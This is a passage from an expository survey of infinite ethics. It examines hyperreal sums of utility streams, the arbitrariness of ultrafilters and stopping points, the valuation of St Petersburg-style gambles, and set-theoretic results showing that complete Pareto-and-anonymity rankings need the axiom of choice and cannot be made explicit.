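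Hyperreal scores for utility streams are older than Rizza's paper. In *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008), Pivato defined a hyperreal welfare function for all real-valued streams, including those that grow exponentially. His function ranks every pair of streams, satisfies Pareto and treats all generations equally. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel published an earlier one in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003). It uses sums over the first n periods, much as Rizza's does.

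Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, also worked out which assumptions lead to such sums. There are three:

- Finite anonymity.
- Separability: the ranking of two streams doesn't depend on the periods in which they are the same.
- A weak continuity condition. Suppose we keep the entries of x and y in some finite set of periods and give both streams the same entries everywhere else. If x then comes out at least as good as y for a large collection of finite sets, x is at least as good as y overall. An ultrafilter again determines which collections are large.

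A ranking satisfies all three conditions if and only if it compares streams by the nonstandard sum of some utility function. The utilities needn't be real numbers, so the result also covers rankings that don't look additive. For example, Pivato shows that the leximin rule, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, amounts to adding up values of a suitable kind when two streams differ in only finitely many periods.

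### Is the impossibility relative to the mathematics?

Rizza adds to this earlier work a claim about impossibility theorems in general. He treats such a theorem as the statement that nothing satisfies a certain formula. In Basu and Mitra's case, the formula describes a function from the set of streams to ℝ that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. Economists usually respond by weakening one of the conditions, which changes the formula. Rizza calls this circumventing the impossibility. He proposes to keep the formula and change what its symbols refer to, so that the symbol for the real numbers refers to ∗ℝ. The sum up to H then satisfies the formula, which in his terms removes the impossibility. He thinks this option is open in general, though he doesn't promise that it will always work.

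The transfer principle can be used to test this claim, though Rizza's paper doesn't do so. Basu and Mitra proved that no function from the set of streams to ℝ satisfies both conditions. This result transfers, so no internal function from the set of nonstandard streams to ∗ℝ satisfies the nonstandard versions of both conditions. A nonstandard stream has a utility for every period in ∗ℕ, including infinite periods such as H and H + 1. Pareto therefore also applies to gains in infinite periods, and finite anonymity also applies to swaps between them.

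The sum up to H extends to nonstandard streams as an internal function, so it has to violate at least one of the conditions there, and in fact it violates both. If a stream has 0 in every period and we raise its utility in period H + 1 to 1, the new stream is better by Pareto, but both streams score 0 because the sum stops at H. If we then swap periods H and H + 1 in the new stream, its score rises from 0 to 1, although swapping two periods should not change it. A larger H doesn't help, because the sum still leaves out the next period.

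Rizza's score avoids these failures because he applies it only to ordinary streams. An ordinary stream's entries in finite periods determine its whole nonstandard extension, so two ordinary streams can't differ only after period H. Rizza thus enlarges the set of numbers but not the set of streams. If we enlarge both and consider only internal functions, the impossibility returns.

No rational number has a square of 2, and by transfer no nonstandard rational number does either, even though there are infinitely many new ones. Moving from the rationals to the reals supplies the missing number, while the theorem about the rationals remains true. Rizza's method is like the move to the reals. He finds a score in a larger set of numbers, but there is still no such score among the real numbers.

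One could respond by allowing external functions, to which transfer doesn't apply. Svensson's method also gives a complete ranking of the nonstandard streams, and by Theorem 4.1 this ranking has a utility function with values in some larger number system. But that system has new streams, which the function doesn't cover, and Basu and Mitra's theorem holds again for the internal functions on these new streams.

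None of this is a reason to reject the score in ethics, because we wanted to rank streams with one utility for each ordinary generation, and period H + 1 is not an ordinary generation. For that purpose, Theorem 6.3 is a gain, because it allows us to add up utilities without discounting and still satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity. It also supports a modest version of Rizza's thesis that Basu and Mitra's theorem reflects a shortage of real numbers. However, Svensson had already shown with his ranking that the two conditions are compatible, without using nonstandard numbers.

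The general thesis is harder to defend. Changing the numbers can help only if the theorem depends on which numbers we use, and some impossibility results don't involve utility functions. Christiano's weak result about lotteries is one of these. Another is the conflict between Pareto and indifference to all infinite rearrangements, so Rizza's sums can't be the same for every rearrangement of a sequence. For example, the sum for (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is exactly one unit greater than the sum for its rearrangement (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).

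Changing the numbers can also make optimisation harder. Rizza sees no natural objection to replacing ℝ with ∗ℕ, because ∗ℕ has every property of ℕ that his formal language can express. But as we saw with smallest members, properties of sets carry over only to internal sets, and the scores of a set of ordinary streams often form an external one. Suppose a planner can give each of the first k generations a utility of 1, for any finite k, and everyone after them gets 0. The scores of her options are 1, 2, 3, …. In the real numbers, every set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. In ∗ℝ these scores have H as an upper bound but no least one, because subtracting 1 from any infinite upper bound leaves a smaller infinite number that is also an upper bound. With the discounted sum x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼x₃ + …, the same options score 1, 1½, 1¾, …. These scores approach 2, the score of the stream in which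 every generation gets 1. The hyperreal score of that stream is H, and the scores 1, 2, 3, … stay infinitely far below it. Standard methods of optimisation rely on limits of this kind, so a planner who adopts a hyperreal score has a function to maximise but can't count on those methods to maximise it.

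## What values do hyperreal sums give, and how arbitrary are they?

Rizza's scores can stop at any infinite number H, because he only needs to show that a suitable score exists. To calculate a particular stream's value, we have to choose H. Ord always stops at ω, where the sum is the number that the running totals represent. This gives ω for 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2ω for 2 + 2 + 2 + …. The table gives more examples, in which ⌊√ω⌋ means the whole part of √ω.

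| Series | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 + 3 + … | 1, 3, 6, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1 + 2 + 4 + … | 1, 3, 7, … | 2^ω − 1 |
| ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … | ½, ¾, ⅞, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |
| 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + … (a 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, …) | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, … | ⌊√ω⌋ |

If a formula gives the total of the first n terms, we can find the hyperreal sum by replacing n with ω. A convergent series gets its ordinary sum or a number infinitesimally close to it, which we can round to the nearest real number if the difference doesn't matter.

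Ord uses the term "lesser infinities" for numbers like ⌊√ω⌋, which are infinite but smaller than every positive real multiple of ω, even ω/1000. He applies the idea to the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a civilisation could live forever on a finite amount of energy if it hibernated for increasingly long stretches between fixed periods of activity. In Ord's theory, this future may be worth only about log ω, an infinitesimal fraction of ω, although people usually take it to be as valuable as one without the hibernation.

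### A sum with no definite sign

The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. After an odd number n of terms the total is (n + 1)/2, and after an even number it is −n/2. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter makes the set of odd positions large, and −ω/2 otherwise. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether the stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

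Ord considers three policies for such cases:

- Leave the sum undefined whenever its value depends on the ultrafilter.
- Pick one ultrafilter and accept its answers. Every series then has a value, but no finite description specifies the whole ultrafilter, so we can't fully say which theory we have adopted.
- Accept a statement about sums as determinately true if it is true on every free ultrafilter, and as determinately false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate.

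He adopts the last policy, which still lets us make many claims about the sum S of the alternating series. It is determinate that S is infinite, that its size is less than ω, and that adding 7 to one term of the series raises S by exactly 7. Only claims such as "S is positive" are indeterminate.

Ord also wonders whether we could average over all ultrafilters, though he hasn't found a satisfactory way to define the average. Intuitively, half of them make the odd positions large and half the even ones, so the average value of S would be ¼. Several older methods for summing divergent series, such as Abel summation, also give ¼.

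### The same ranking as overtaking

One stream has a determinately higher value than another exactly when it is better under the overtaking criterion. Ord states this without a proof, but the proof is short:

1. Let D be the set of numbers n for which x has a higher running total than y after n periods. By the definition of order in the hyperreals, x has a higher value than y if and only if D is large.
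2. Suppose x overtakes y. Then D leaves out only finitely many numbers, so it is large on every free ultrafilter.
3. Suppose x doesn't overtake y. Then D leaves out infinitely many numbers, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < …. Take any free ultrafilter and use it to build another: a set A is large on the new ultrafilter if the numbers k for which cₖ is in A form a large set on the old one. The new collection also has all four properties of a free ultrafilter.
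4. D contains none of the numbers cₖ, so it isn't large on the new ultrafilter. On that ultrafilter, x doesn't have a higher value than y.

Ord's preferred policy therefore ranks only pairs of streams that economists could already rank. He accepts this, and considers the complaint that his theory is merely a study of growth rates in disguise. He replies that we could say the same about irrational numbers. Instead of calling the area of a circle πr², we could talk about the areas of polygons with more and more sides, but mathematics would be much harder.

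Hyperreal sums measure how much better one stream is than another, and we can multiply them by probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of (1, 1, 1, …), with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.6ω, so it is better than a guarantee of (½, ½, ½, …), which is worth 0.5ω. We could reach the same verdict without hyperreals by applying the overtaking criterion to the expected utility in each period, but hyperreals make such comparisons easier.

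### Three values for one gamble

For gambles, we also have to decide what to add up first. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, and its value depends on the method:

- Toss by toss, each possible number of tosses contributes 1, so the gamble is worth ω.
- By utility level, we go through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, … and multiply each by its probability. This gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …, with a 1 only at the powers of 2. The total up to level n is ⌊log₂ n⌋, so the gamble is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋.
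- By quantile, we arrange the outcomes from worst to best and add up payoffs as the probability runs from 0 to 1. The worst half pays 2, the next quarter pays 4, and so on. Payoffs grow without limit near 1, so we stop at 1 − 1/ω, as Ord does for other integrals that become infinite at a point.

Let m be ⌊log₂ ω⌋. In the quantile calculation, the first m prizes fit in completely and contribute 1 each. The remaining probability, 1/2ᵐ − 1/ω, pays 2ᵐ⁺¹. The gamble is therefore worth

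m + 2 − 2ᵐ⁺¹/ω

which is at least m and less than m + 1. This is close to the value by utility level, but infinitely far below the value by tosses.

Whether we add toss by toss or by utility level can reverse a choice. Let Heaven be one unit of utility a day forever, worth ω, and compare a 1% chance of it with the St Petersburg gamble. If we add toss by toss, the gamble is worth ω and the chance of Heaven is worth 0.01ω, so the gamble is a hundred times better. If we add by utility level, the chance of Heaven is infinitely better, because any gamble with only finite payoffs is then worth infinitely less than ω. This reversal doesn't depend on the ultrafilter, so fixing one wouldn't prevent it.

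Ord uses utility levels in his main calculation, although the method has a serious flaw. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble whatever happens, so its prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. If we add up both games as far as level 8, the St Petersburg prizes 2, 4 and 8 contribute 3 in total, but the Petrograd prizes 3 and 5 contribute only 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75. The Petrograd total is also lower at every higher power of 2. So on an ultrafilter that makes the set of powers of 2 large, the Petrograd game is worth slightly less than the St Petersburg gamble, and it is indeterminate which game is better.

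Ord acknowledges the related problem that his method can't cleanly show that doubling every prize doubles a gamble's value. He suggests quantiles as a promising solution. Quantiles handle both this case and the Petrograd game. Doubling the prizes exactly doubles the value, and the Petrograd game is worth 1 − 1/ω more than the St Petersburg game on every ultrafilter. Ord also hopes that quantiles will give a half chance of a gamble half its value, but with a cutoff at 1 − 1/ω they don't. If the St Petersburg gamble is worth Q, a half chance of it is worth ½Q − ½, because the cutoff removes twice as much of the gamble's own probability.

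This violates Independence. The gamble is better than a sure outcome worth Q − ½, but a half chance of that outcome is better than a half chance of the gamble, since it is worth ½Q − ¼, ignoring an infinitesimal. The method by utility level avoids this reversal because it makes a half chance of the gamble worth exactly ½⌊log₂ ω⌋. Each method therefore treats either probabilities or payoffs correctly, but not both.

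### A gamble worth more than it can pay

When its expected utility is summed by utility level, the St Petersburg gamble has exactly the same value as a future with one unit of utility in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because both have running totals of ⌊log₂ n⌋. On Ord's theory, it is therefore reasonable to trade that future, whose total utility is infinite, for a ticket to the gamble, even though the ticket holder is certain to win only a finite prize and regret the trade.

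Ord considers the view that no guaranteed outcome can have a lesser infinity as its value. The gamble would then rank above all finite outcomes and below all infinite ones. But his own method gives such values to sparse futures, so he would need different theories for gambles and for streams. His best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than all its possible outcomes. He admits that this has drawbacks, and Lin's predictable loss of fifty dollars is an example.

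He also has to change the Continuity axiom, since no real-valued probability of Heaven is exactly as good as a St Petersburg ticket valued at ⌊log₂ ω⌋. He could drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities, in which case a ⌊log₂ ω⌋/ω chance of Heaven would be exactly as good as the ticket. A version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses infinitesimal probabilities, but it covers only internal preferences.

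### Why stop at ω?

Ord admits he has no principled reason for stopping the sum at ω. The sum should include every finite period and nothing else, but stopping at ω also includes infinite positions, such as those between ω/2 and ω. He calls this spillover. Stopping at ω/2 would exclude those positions and still cover every finite period, but it would include other infinite positions, because there is no smallest infinite number.

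He suggests that the choice may not matter, just as any platinum rod could have served as the standard metre. This works for simple sums. If we stop at 2ω instead, (1, 1, 1, …) is worth 2ω and (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 4ω, so the second is still twice as good. But the analogy fails for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, because a longer rod only rescales measurements, while a different stopping point can turn an infinitely good stream into an infinitely bad one. The number 2ω is even on every ultrafilter, so the sum up to 2ω is always −ω, but 2ω − 1 is always odd, so the sum up to there is always ω. The stopping point also affects the policy of trusting only what is true on every ultrafilter, since with 2ω this policy compares running totals only after even numbers of periods.

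Integrals have a similar defect, which Ord calls the grid problem. When utility flows continuously, his method uses only the totals after whole numbers of days. Suppose the total after x days is x · sin²(πx). This is zero at the end of every day but equals x at midday, so its peaks grow without limit. The method gives this stream a value of 0 on every ultrafilter and ranks it below a single gain of one unit. Checking the totals at midday instead would give an infinite value.

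The method also has trouble when individual periods have infinite value. A world with ω units of utility in every period, (ω, ω, ω, …), would seem to be worth ω · ω = ω². But (1, 3, 5, …) has running totals 1, 4, 9, …, so it is also worth ω², even though it is worse in every period. Ord suggests that we could instead divide each period's ω units among infinitely many places and add up larger and larger blocks of places and periods together, but he hasn't developed this into a complete theory.

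### Do isomorphic number systems help?

Ord finds some reassurance in a theorem about the hyperreals. If the continuum hypothesis is true, all the free ultrafilters he considers give isomorphic number systems, meaning that we can match up the numbers of any two in a way that preserves order, addition and multiplication. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

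But the isomorphism theorem doesn't determine the value of any particular sum. An isomorphism need not pair the ω of one system with the ω of the other, and in some cases it can't pair a series' value in one system with its value in the other. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive in one system and negative in the other, and an isomorphism always pairs positive numbers with positive numbers.

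### The dispute about infinitesimal probabilities

Philosophers have had a similar argument about probability. In a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, ordinary probability theory gives each ticket a chance of zero, although one of them will win. With hyperreals, each ticket can have an infinitesimal chance instead, which raises the question of which infinitesimal to use.

Alexander Pruss argued in 2018 that there is no rational way to choose among infinitesimal probabilities. His first theorem uses the fact that every finite hyperreal is a real number plus an infinitesimal remainder, which may be zero. If we multiply every remainder in any assignment of probabilities by 3, so that ½ + ε becomes ½ + 3ε, the new probabilities still obey the usual laws for finite combinations of events. They also give the same ranking of bets with finitely many real-valued prizes, even after we learn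 new information. So we can't tell from a person's preferences among these bets whether each ticket has a chance of ε or 3ε. His second theorem maps a suitable hyperreal system onto itself in a way that changes a chosen infinitesimal but leaves every real number fixed.

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, and the Applicability of Hyperreals*, reply that Pruss's alternative probabilities are external, so the transfer principle doesn't apply to them. They analyse his theorems in a companion paper, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020). Suppose there are H tickets, where H is an infinite even number, and each has a chance of 1/H. Multiplying the infinitesimal remainders by 3 raises each ticket's chance to 3/H. But half of the tickets together still have a chance of ½, because ½ has no remainder, even though their individual chances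 now add up to 3/2. An internal probability function can't behave like this because, by transfer, the probability of a hyperfinite set is the sum of its members' probabilities. So if H tickets are equally likely, each must have a chance of exactly 1/H.

Bottazzi and Katz also answer the complaint that nobody can specify a particular hyperreal system. In 2004 Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah explicitly defined one. Pruss accepts this and bases his argument on the choice of infinitesimals within a system.

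The defence works for a lottery with H tickets, but it doesn't determine H. Bottazzi and Katz themselves deny that a physical process has a single correct set of possible outcomes. The choice may seem unimportant if it changes probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts. Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten used this argument to defend a theory in which an ultrafilter determines the probability of every set of natural numbers. The odd numbers have a probability of exactly ½ on some ultrafilters and infinitesimally more on others.

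Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, points out that the probabilities of other sets are far less determinate. For example, the numbers with an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999 and so on) make up about 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only about 9% of those up to 9,999, and their share keeps swinging between roughly these levels. Depending on the ultrafilter, the probability of this set can be close to 1/11 or close to 10/11.

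### Why the defence doesn't carry over to utility

In the lottery, H determines each ticket's chance, because the tickets are equally likely and their chances must add up to 1. But the utilities of a stream don't have to add up to any particular total. Requiring the sum to be internal excludes some strange alternatives, but the sums up to ω, 2ω and 2ω − 1 are all internal, and as we have seen, a stream can be good by one of them and bad by another. Kanovei and Shelah's system doesn't solve this either, because we still have to choose an infinite number at which to stop.

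The arbitrariness also matters more for utility than for probability. Pruss's alternative probabilities rank ordinary bets the same way, so one could treat the choice between them as only a choice of labels. But changing the ultrafilter or the stopping point can change which stream we should choose. For example, consider a stream with one unit of utility in every period whose number has an odd number of digits, and zero in all others. Depending on the ultrafilter and stopping point, it is worth anywhere from about ω/11 to about 10ω/11, so it may be much better or much worse than (½, ½, ½, …).

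Ord mentions the surreal numbers as a possible alternative, because ω has a more special role in them and might be a less arbitrary place to stop. But Bottazzi and Katz point out that the surreals have no transfer principle of their own and that mathematicians still lack a well-behaved theory of integration for them. Ord's method extends ordinary sums and integrals to infinite bounds, so a surreal version would first need another way to do this.

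### How much should timing matter?

Ord's values also depend on when things happen. Putting an empty period before (1, 2, 3, …) gives (0, 1, 2, …) and lowers the value by ω, though the delay takes nothing away from anyone. Ord replies that taking one unit from every period of the original stream also gives (0, 1, 2, …), which is worse by the Pareto principle. Any theory that satisfies Pareto must therefore treat the delay as a loss. This is a good reply for streams that keep improving, but critics have found cases it doesn't cover.

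In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied defends Ord's approach on more general grounds. Infinity plus one equals infinity because we count two infinite collections as equal whenever we can pair up their members. An infinite rearrangement is such a pairing, so once we stop measuring size this way, we should expect rearrangements to change a stream's value.

A reader of Schmied's post raises an objection using the streams (1, −1, 2, −2, …) and (−1, 1, −2, 2, …), which contain the same gains and losses in a slightly different order. If the ultrafilter contains the set of even positions, both streams are worth 0. With a 0 added to the front of each, the same ultrafilter makes the first worth ω/2 and the second −ω/2. Adding an empty period to both streams turns a tie into an infinite difference, although the better stream's only advantage is that each gain comes before the matching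 loss. The reader adds that with discounting, which Ord wants to avoid, the difference would be only finite.

The objection works against anyone who picks one ultrafilter. Under Ord's own policy, the verdict is the same with or without the extra period. The first stream is determinately at least as good as the second, but it is indeterminate whether the first is better. Still, the first stream can only be tied with the second or infinitely better, which is odd when they differ only by swaps between neighbouring periods.

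Another worry is that, on this theory, we might improve the world by harming everyone and moving people around. Suppose that people's utilities in order are 0, 2, 0, 2, …, for a total of about ω. If we lower everyone's utility by 0.1, then rearrange the same people so that two of the better-off come before each of the worse-off, giving 1.9, 1.9, −0.1, 1.9, 1.9, −0.1, …, the total rises to about 1.23ω. Schmied can explain why the rearrangement changes the total, but not why that change should make up for a loss to every person. This matters less for generations, which can't change places in time, than for an infinite population spread through space, where there isn't even a natural place to start adding.

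## Can a complete ranking of infinite streams be written down?

Svensson proved that some complete ranking of utility streams satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity, and hyperreal sums give one once we fix a free ultrafilter. But a planner can't use either method to work out how to rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …). In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, even if Pareto is weakened to Weak Pareto. Later proofs have confirmed this, although the exact result depends on how "explicitly" is defined.

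### What the axiom of choice adds

Most mathematics rests on the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a list of assumptions about which sets exist. The axiom of choice is the additional assumption that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. We don't need the axiom when we can give a rule for picking. For example, if the sets contain only natural numbers, we can pick the smallest member of each. Sets of real numbers or of utility streams may have no smallest member, and often no other rule is available.

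The axiom of dependent choice is weaker than the full axiom of choice. It says that if every member of a nonempty set has at least one possible successor in the set, then there is an infinite sequence in which each member is followed by one of its possible successors. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms alone guarantee such sequences of every finite length, but not an infinite one. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis.

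Svensson proves that a complete ranking exists by extending the Suppes–Sen grading principle, which leaves many pairs of streams unranked. We can take any unranked pair, declare one stream better and add every comparison that then follows by transitivity, without ever producing a contradiction. But there are uncountably many pairs, so we can't rank them all by working through a list, and the proof uses the axiom of choice to settle them together.

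With hyperreal sums, a free ultrafilter settles the open comparisons. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes the resulting ranking without hyperreals. Stream x is at least as good as y if x's running total is at least as high as y's after each period in a large set. If "large" means all but finitely many periods, this rule is explicit but incomplete. It becomes complete only if the large sets are those in a free ultrafilter.

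We can decide some comparisons by choosing which sets the ultrafilter makes large. Lauwers notes that an ultrafilter can make the multiples of 2 large, as well as the multiples of 3, of 4 and so on. If the multiples of 2 are large, the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good, because their running totals agree after every even number of periods. But no such list of requirements determines the whole ultrafilter. Proving that free ultrafilters exist doesn't require the full axiom of choice, but dependent choice is not enough.

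### A ranking that isn't measurable

Zame's proof that the axiom of choice is unavoidable uses coin tosses. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each generation's utility in a stream, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A set of streams is measurable if the tosses determine the probability that the stream belongs to it. Measurability is defined the same way for sets of pairs of streams, and a ranking is measurable if the set of pairs (x, y) with x at least as good as y is measurable.

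Now suppose that a complete ranking of these streams satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity and is measurable. Generate x and y with separate coins.

1. Fix y. Rearranging finitely many entries of x doesn't affect whether x is better than y. By a theorem known as the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, any event that ignores such rearrangements has probability 0 or 1. So a random x is better than this y with probability 0 or 1.
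2. Rearranging finitely many entries of y doesn't change which of these two probabilities is correct. By the same law, it is the same for almost every y. So the overall probability that x is better than y is also 0 or 1.
3. We generated x and y in the same way, so y has the same probability of being better than x. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0. With probability 1, then, neither stream is better, and since the ranking is complete, they are equally good.
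4. We can therefore find a single stream z that is exactly as good as a random x with probability 1.
5. Let x′ be the same as x, but with the first entry changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This is also a sequence of fair coin tosses, so x′ is exactly as good as z with probability 1. It follows that x and x′ are equally good. But one of them has a higher first entry and they agree everywhere else, so Pareto ranks that one higher.

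If utilities can be any number from 0 to 1, Zame needs only Weak Pareto. He raises every entry slightly instead of changing the first one. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, Weak Pareto is too weak for such a result because it applies to just one pair, (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 0, 0, …). We can satisfy it by ranking (1, 1, 1, …) first and all other streams as equal.

### What nobody can prove or define

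Zame's result is consistent with Svensson's because the axiom of choice implies that non-measurable sets exist. In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of set theory, meaning a structure in which given axioms are true, where the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice hold and every set of real numbers is measurable. Taking entries alternately from x and y and reading them as binary digits turns each pair of streams into a real number, and a non-measurable set of pairs into a non-measurable set of numbers. So Solovay's model contains no complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. Models with the full axiom of choice do contain one. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice therefore neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists, and Svensson's result needs a further axiom.

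Zame shows that nobody can prove from the usual axioms of set theory, including the axiom of choice, that a particular definable relation is a complete ranking satisfying both conditions. A relation is definable in his sense if a formula of set theory picks it out, where the formula may also mention a real number and ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite). The result leaves open whether some formula does define such a ranking.

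The result also applies to the hyperreal system that Kanovei and Shelah defined explicitly. If we could define a number H in that system and prove that it is infinite, the sums up to H would give a definable ranking that provably satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. The result rules out such a ranking, so we can't define such an H and prove that it is infinite, even though the number system itself is explicit.

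### Two more kinds of irregular set

Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion without probabilities. A collection of infinite sets of natural numbers is *non-Ramsey* if every infinite set of natural numbers has an infinite subset that belongs to the collection and another that does not. No such collection exists in Solovay's model. Lauwers builds one from any complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and Infinite Pareto, which applies only when infinitely many generations gain.

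Let S = {n₁, n₂, n₃, …} be an infinite set of natural numbers in increasing order. Let S₁ contain the numbers from n₁ up to but not including n₂, from n₃ up to but not including n₄, and so on, and let S₂ contain the blocks in between. If S is the set of odd numbers, S₁ is {1, 2, 5, 6, …} and S₂ is {3, 4, 7, 8, …}. We can read S₁ and S₂ as streams, with a 1 in each period the set contains and a 0 in all others. The collection consists of every S for which S₂ is better than S₁.

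Suppose S is in the collection, and remove n₁. The blocks swap roles, so the new first stream is the old S₂, and the new second stream is the old S₁ without its first block. Losing that block can't make S₁ better, so the new first stream is better than the new second, and the smaller set is outside the collection. Lauwers uses similar but longer arguments to show that every S outside the collection has an infinite subset inside it.

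Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) show in *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets* that a complete ranking with Pareto and finite anonymity always gives a third kind of set, one without the *Baire property*. A set of streams is open if, for each stream in it, finitely many entries are enough to show that the stream belongs to the set. A set is sparse if we can extend any finite beginning of a stream by finitely many entries so that no continuation lies in the set. A set has the Baire property if it differs from some open set only by streams in the union of countably many sparse sets.

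Solovay's model depends on the assumption that an inaccessible cardinal, a certain very large infinite number, is consistent with the usual axioms. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, note that Saharon Shelah's 1984 work gives a model with dependent choice in which every set of real numbers has the Baire property, without that assumption. Shelah's model therefore makes the independence result more secure.

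The converse implications fail. Dubey and Laguzzi construct a model in which non-measurable sets, non-Ramsey collections and sets without the Baire property exist, but no complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and Infinite Pareto. Such a ranking therefore requires more of the axiom of choice than all three kinds of set together. In another model, they have a non-Ramsey collection but every set of real numbers is measurable, so by Zame's theorem no complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and full Pareto. They leave open whether some model has a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and Infinite Pareto but none that satisfies finite anonymity and full Pareto.

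### When a complete ranking can be explicit

We saw that weaker versions of Pareto sometimes allow a real-valued score. They allow an explicit complete ranking in exactly the same cases:

- If Pareto applies whenever the share of generations who gain keeps returning to some positive level, Dubey and colleagues show that a complete ranking gives a non-Ramsey collection, even with only two utility levels.
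- If it applies only when that share tends to 1, Dubey and colleagues show that an explicit ranking exists if and only if there are finitely many levels. The same is true of Petri's condition, under which the share must stay above some positive level. His score is already an explicit ranking for finitely many levels, and any ranking that satisfies his condition also satisfies the weaker one.
- If all but finitely many generations must gain, Dubey and Laguzzi show that an explicit ranking exists if and only if no subset of the levels is ordered like the integers. For Weak Pareto, the negative half of this result goes back to a 2011 paper by Dubey.

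A ranking can be written down explicitly even if no real-valued score represents it. If we rank streams by the first generation's utility and use later generations only to break ties, the ranking is complete, explicit and satisfies Pareto, though not finite anonymity. But if utilities can be any number from 0 to 1, no real-valued score represents it, just as none represents the similar ranking of pairs of real numbers. Explicit rankings can also satisfy some conditions that favour the worse off. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, describe rankings that satisfy Strong Equity if every non-empty set of possible utilities has a lowest member.

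### A mistake about ties

Zame also made a stronger claim, his Theorem 1. He argued that any strict preference that respects finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs of streams without a winner. A complete ranking would then treat almost all pairs as ties, which would make it nearly useless even if someone could describe it. Greinecker and Nielsen show that this is wrong:

1. Put two streams in the same class if we can turn one into the other by rearranging finitely many entries. There are only countably many such rearrangements, and the chance that a particular one turns a random x into an independent random y is zero. So two random streams belong to the same class with probability zero.
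2. The Suppes–Sen grading principle gives a partial ranking of these classes, in which no two different classes tie.
3. By Szpilrajn's theorem, we can extend it to a complete ranking of the classes that still has no ties between different classes.
4. Rank streams by their classes. The ranking satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity, and two streams tie only if they are in the same class. So with probability 1, one of two random streams is strictly better.

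Svensson used almost the same method, but his version of the extension can create additional ties.

Zame's error concerns inner measure, the highest probability of any measurable set contained in a given set. He showed correctly that the set of pairs in which x is better has inner measure zero, and so does the set in which y is better. He then concluded that their union has inner measure zero. This step is valid for measurable sets, but two non-measurable sets can each have inner measure zero and together contain every pair. The error doesn't affect the proof that no complete ranking is measurable, because that proof assumes measurability to derive a contradiction. The results about what nobody can prove or define depend only on that proof, so they also still hold.

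In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen add that the strict preference in their example is as far from measurable as a set can be. If two streams are generated by coin tosses, one is almost certainly better than the other, but the tosses don't determine a probability that the first is better.

### Is an incomplete rule enough?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't use Svensson's ranking, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice. One reply is that policymakers can use an explicit rule that leaves some pairs unranked, such as the overtaking criterion.

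If fair coin tosses determine every entry of two streams, such rules will, with probability 1, fail to rank them. The difference between their running totals goes up and down at random and changes sign infinitely often, so neither stream overtakes the other. No measurable rule that respects finite anonymity does better, because steps 1 to 3 of the coin-toss argument show that neither of two random streams is better, whether or not the rule is complete. Zame's Theorem 1 therefore holds for measurable preferences.

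A planner rarely has to choose between two streams with identical odds. Suppose one policy gives each generation a 51% chance of utility 1, and the other a 50% chance. After n generations, the first policy's lead is about n/100, so its stream overtakes the other with probability 1. The overtaking criterion is mainly a problem when the options have very similar long-run prospects, and then the choice may matter less.

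The planner can also settle unranked pairs as they come up. After each decision, she records the result and everything that follows from it by transitivity, so later decisions stay consistent with earlier ones. This doesn't need the axiom of choice, because she makes only finitely many decisions. But she can't state in advance a rule that settles every pair. Another planner could also settle the same pairs differently without violating either condition.

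An explicit rule may still be impossible to apply. Consider only the streams that a computer program can generate. We can list all the programs, then go through the pairs of streams in order. Whenever a pair is still unranked, we rank the stream whose program comes first in the list higher. This defines a complete ranking of these streams that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity, without the axiom of choice. But there is no general method for telling whether a pair is still unranked, since this can depend on infinitely many entries. The overtaking criterion has the same difficulty, because a lead over any finite number of entries may not last. To apply it, a planner needs a formula for the running totals, or some other proof of how they behave in the long run.

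## Can infinite worlds be ranked when their locations have no natural order?

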